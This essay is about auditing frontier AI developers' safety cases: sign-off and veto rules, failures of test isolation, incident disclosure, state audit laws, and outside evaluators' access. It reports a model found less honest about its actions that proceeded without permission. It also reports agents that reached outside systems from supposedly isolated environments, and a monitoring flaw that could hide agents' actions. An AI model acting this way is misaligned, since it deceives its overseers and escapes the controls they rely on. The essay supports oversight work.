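OpenAI's principles for training frontier AI safely also specify who signs off on the safety case, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on a Chinese technology news site. Several senior managers review the case, such as the head of the research team, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the training run. In their performance reviews, the managers responsible for the run also answer for the safety case and any incidents. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

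Outsiders can dispute the guidelines, but they can't yet check a specific claim against evidence. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff to the people who hold a veto, so that approval doesn't rest with one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, since a log of only successful breaches wouldn't show how often the safeguards were needed. He doubts that even the full list would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

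OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release. The company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead without asking permission.

### Isolation that turned out to be false

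Developers test risky abilities in environments they believe are isolated from the outside world. That belief proved wrong in two cases made public in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was running in a supposedly isolated environment reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that it had misconfigured some cyber evaluations, so they were not isolated from the real systems of three organisations.

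An auditor needs evidence for the claim that "the test environment has no internet access." The entry should name the configuration and state when someone last tried to reach the internet from inside the environment, who tried and what they found. It should also expire whenever someone changes the network. In September, a configuration error gave another OpenAI research model limited internet access, two months after the company had begun tightening its controls.

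OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI now runs such tests continuously and no longer relies on isolation alone.

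The housing office similarly assumes, on a smaller scale, that its agent can't pay without approval. It should test this by trying to make an unapproved payment from the agent's account before launch and after every update.

Auditors also can't assume that a developer's list of incidents is complete. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them. In September, OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour, but warned that the first six were not a full account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. An auditor could compare the list with complaints from outside organisations, much as the housing auditor started from the posted letters rather than the log.

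### Who has to be audited

Until recently, developers decided whether to let anyone check these records. Illinois will change that with SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. California is adding a registry of auditors. Its value will depend on what auditors have to prove to be listed, since names and addresses alone wouldn't show whether they can judge a safety case.

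The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader but voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

A yearly audit is slow for this industry. Anthropic would publish two to four risk reports between audits, and OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of its predecessor. By the time an auditor finished examining one model, customers might be using another. Auditors would do better to audit how the developer reaches its decisions and test a sample of them, including some made under time pressure.

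An audit's scope matters as much as its frequency. Anthropic already commissions a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. A company could pass such a review with a badly argued case if it published every report on time with the required signatures. If the audits under state law are equally narrow, they will mostly confirm that the required documents exist.

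### Can outside auditors judge these records?

The strongest evidence that outside auditors can find flaws a developer has missed is the work METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI's staff had presumably had much longer to look for them.

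The terms of the visit limited the researchers' access and what they could disclose. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

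Developers reasonably worry that an evaluator who learns how they train their models could take that knowledge to a rival. Having evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and work on company devices deals with much of this risk. But the worry doesn't justify preventing an auditor from telling the public that a passage is missing, or from retesting a flaw after the company says it has fixed it.

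Outside evaluators' access seems to be improving. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier evaluations. METR wants such assessments to become regular across the industry. But participation was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could have declined.

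Reviewers' skill is harder to assess. Anthropic admits in its policy that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review, and calls its own approach an experiment. A financial auditor can learn to check signatures and dates in a safety case, but judging whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test takes specialised knowledge that few people have. Many of those people presumably work for the developers or might want to. METR's reviews show that competent outsiders exist, but not that there are enough of them to review every developer every year.

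Auditors also lack agreed criteria. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic calls for a "strong argument" that a model won't cause a catastrophe, but acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Common standards would make it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result, but the companies being audited would have helped write those standards.

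On present evidence, auditors' limited access is a more urgent problem than the lack of an agreed method. Two researchers found serious flaws in three weeks, so skilled people can do useful work without such a method. A law could give auditors the right to choose their own samples, retest fixes and report every redaction. Without those rights, even a skilled auditor can vouch only for what the developer agreed to show her.
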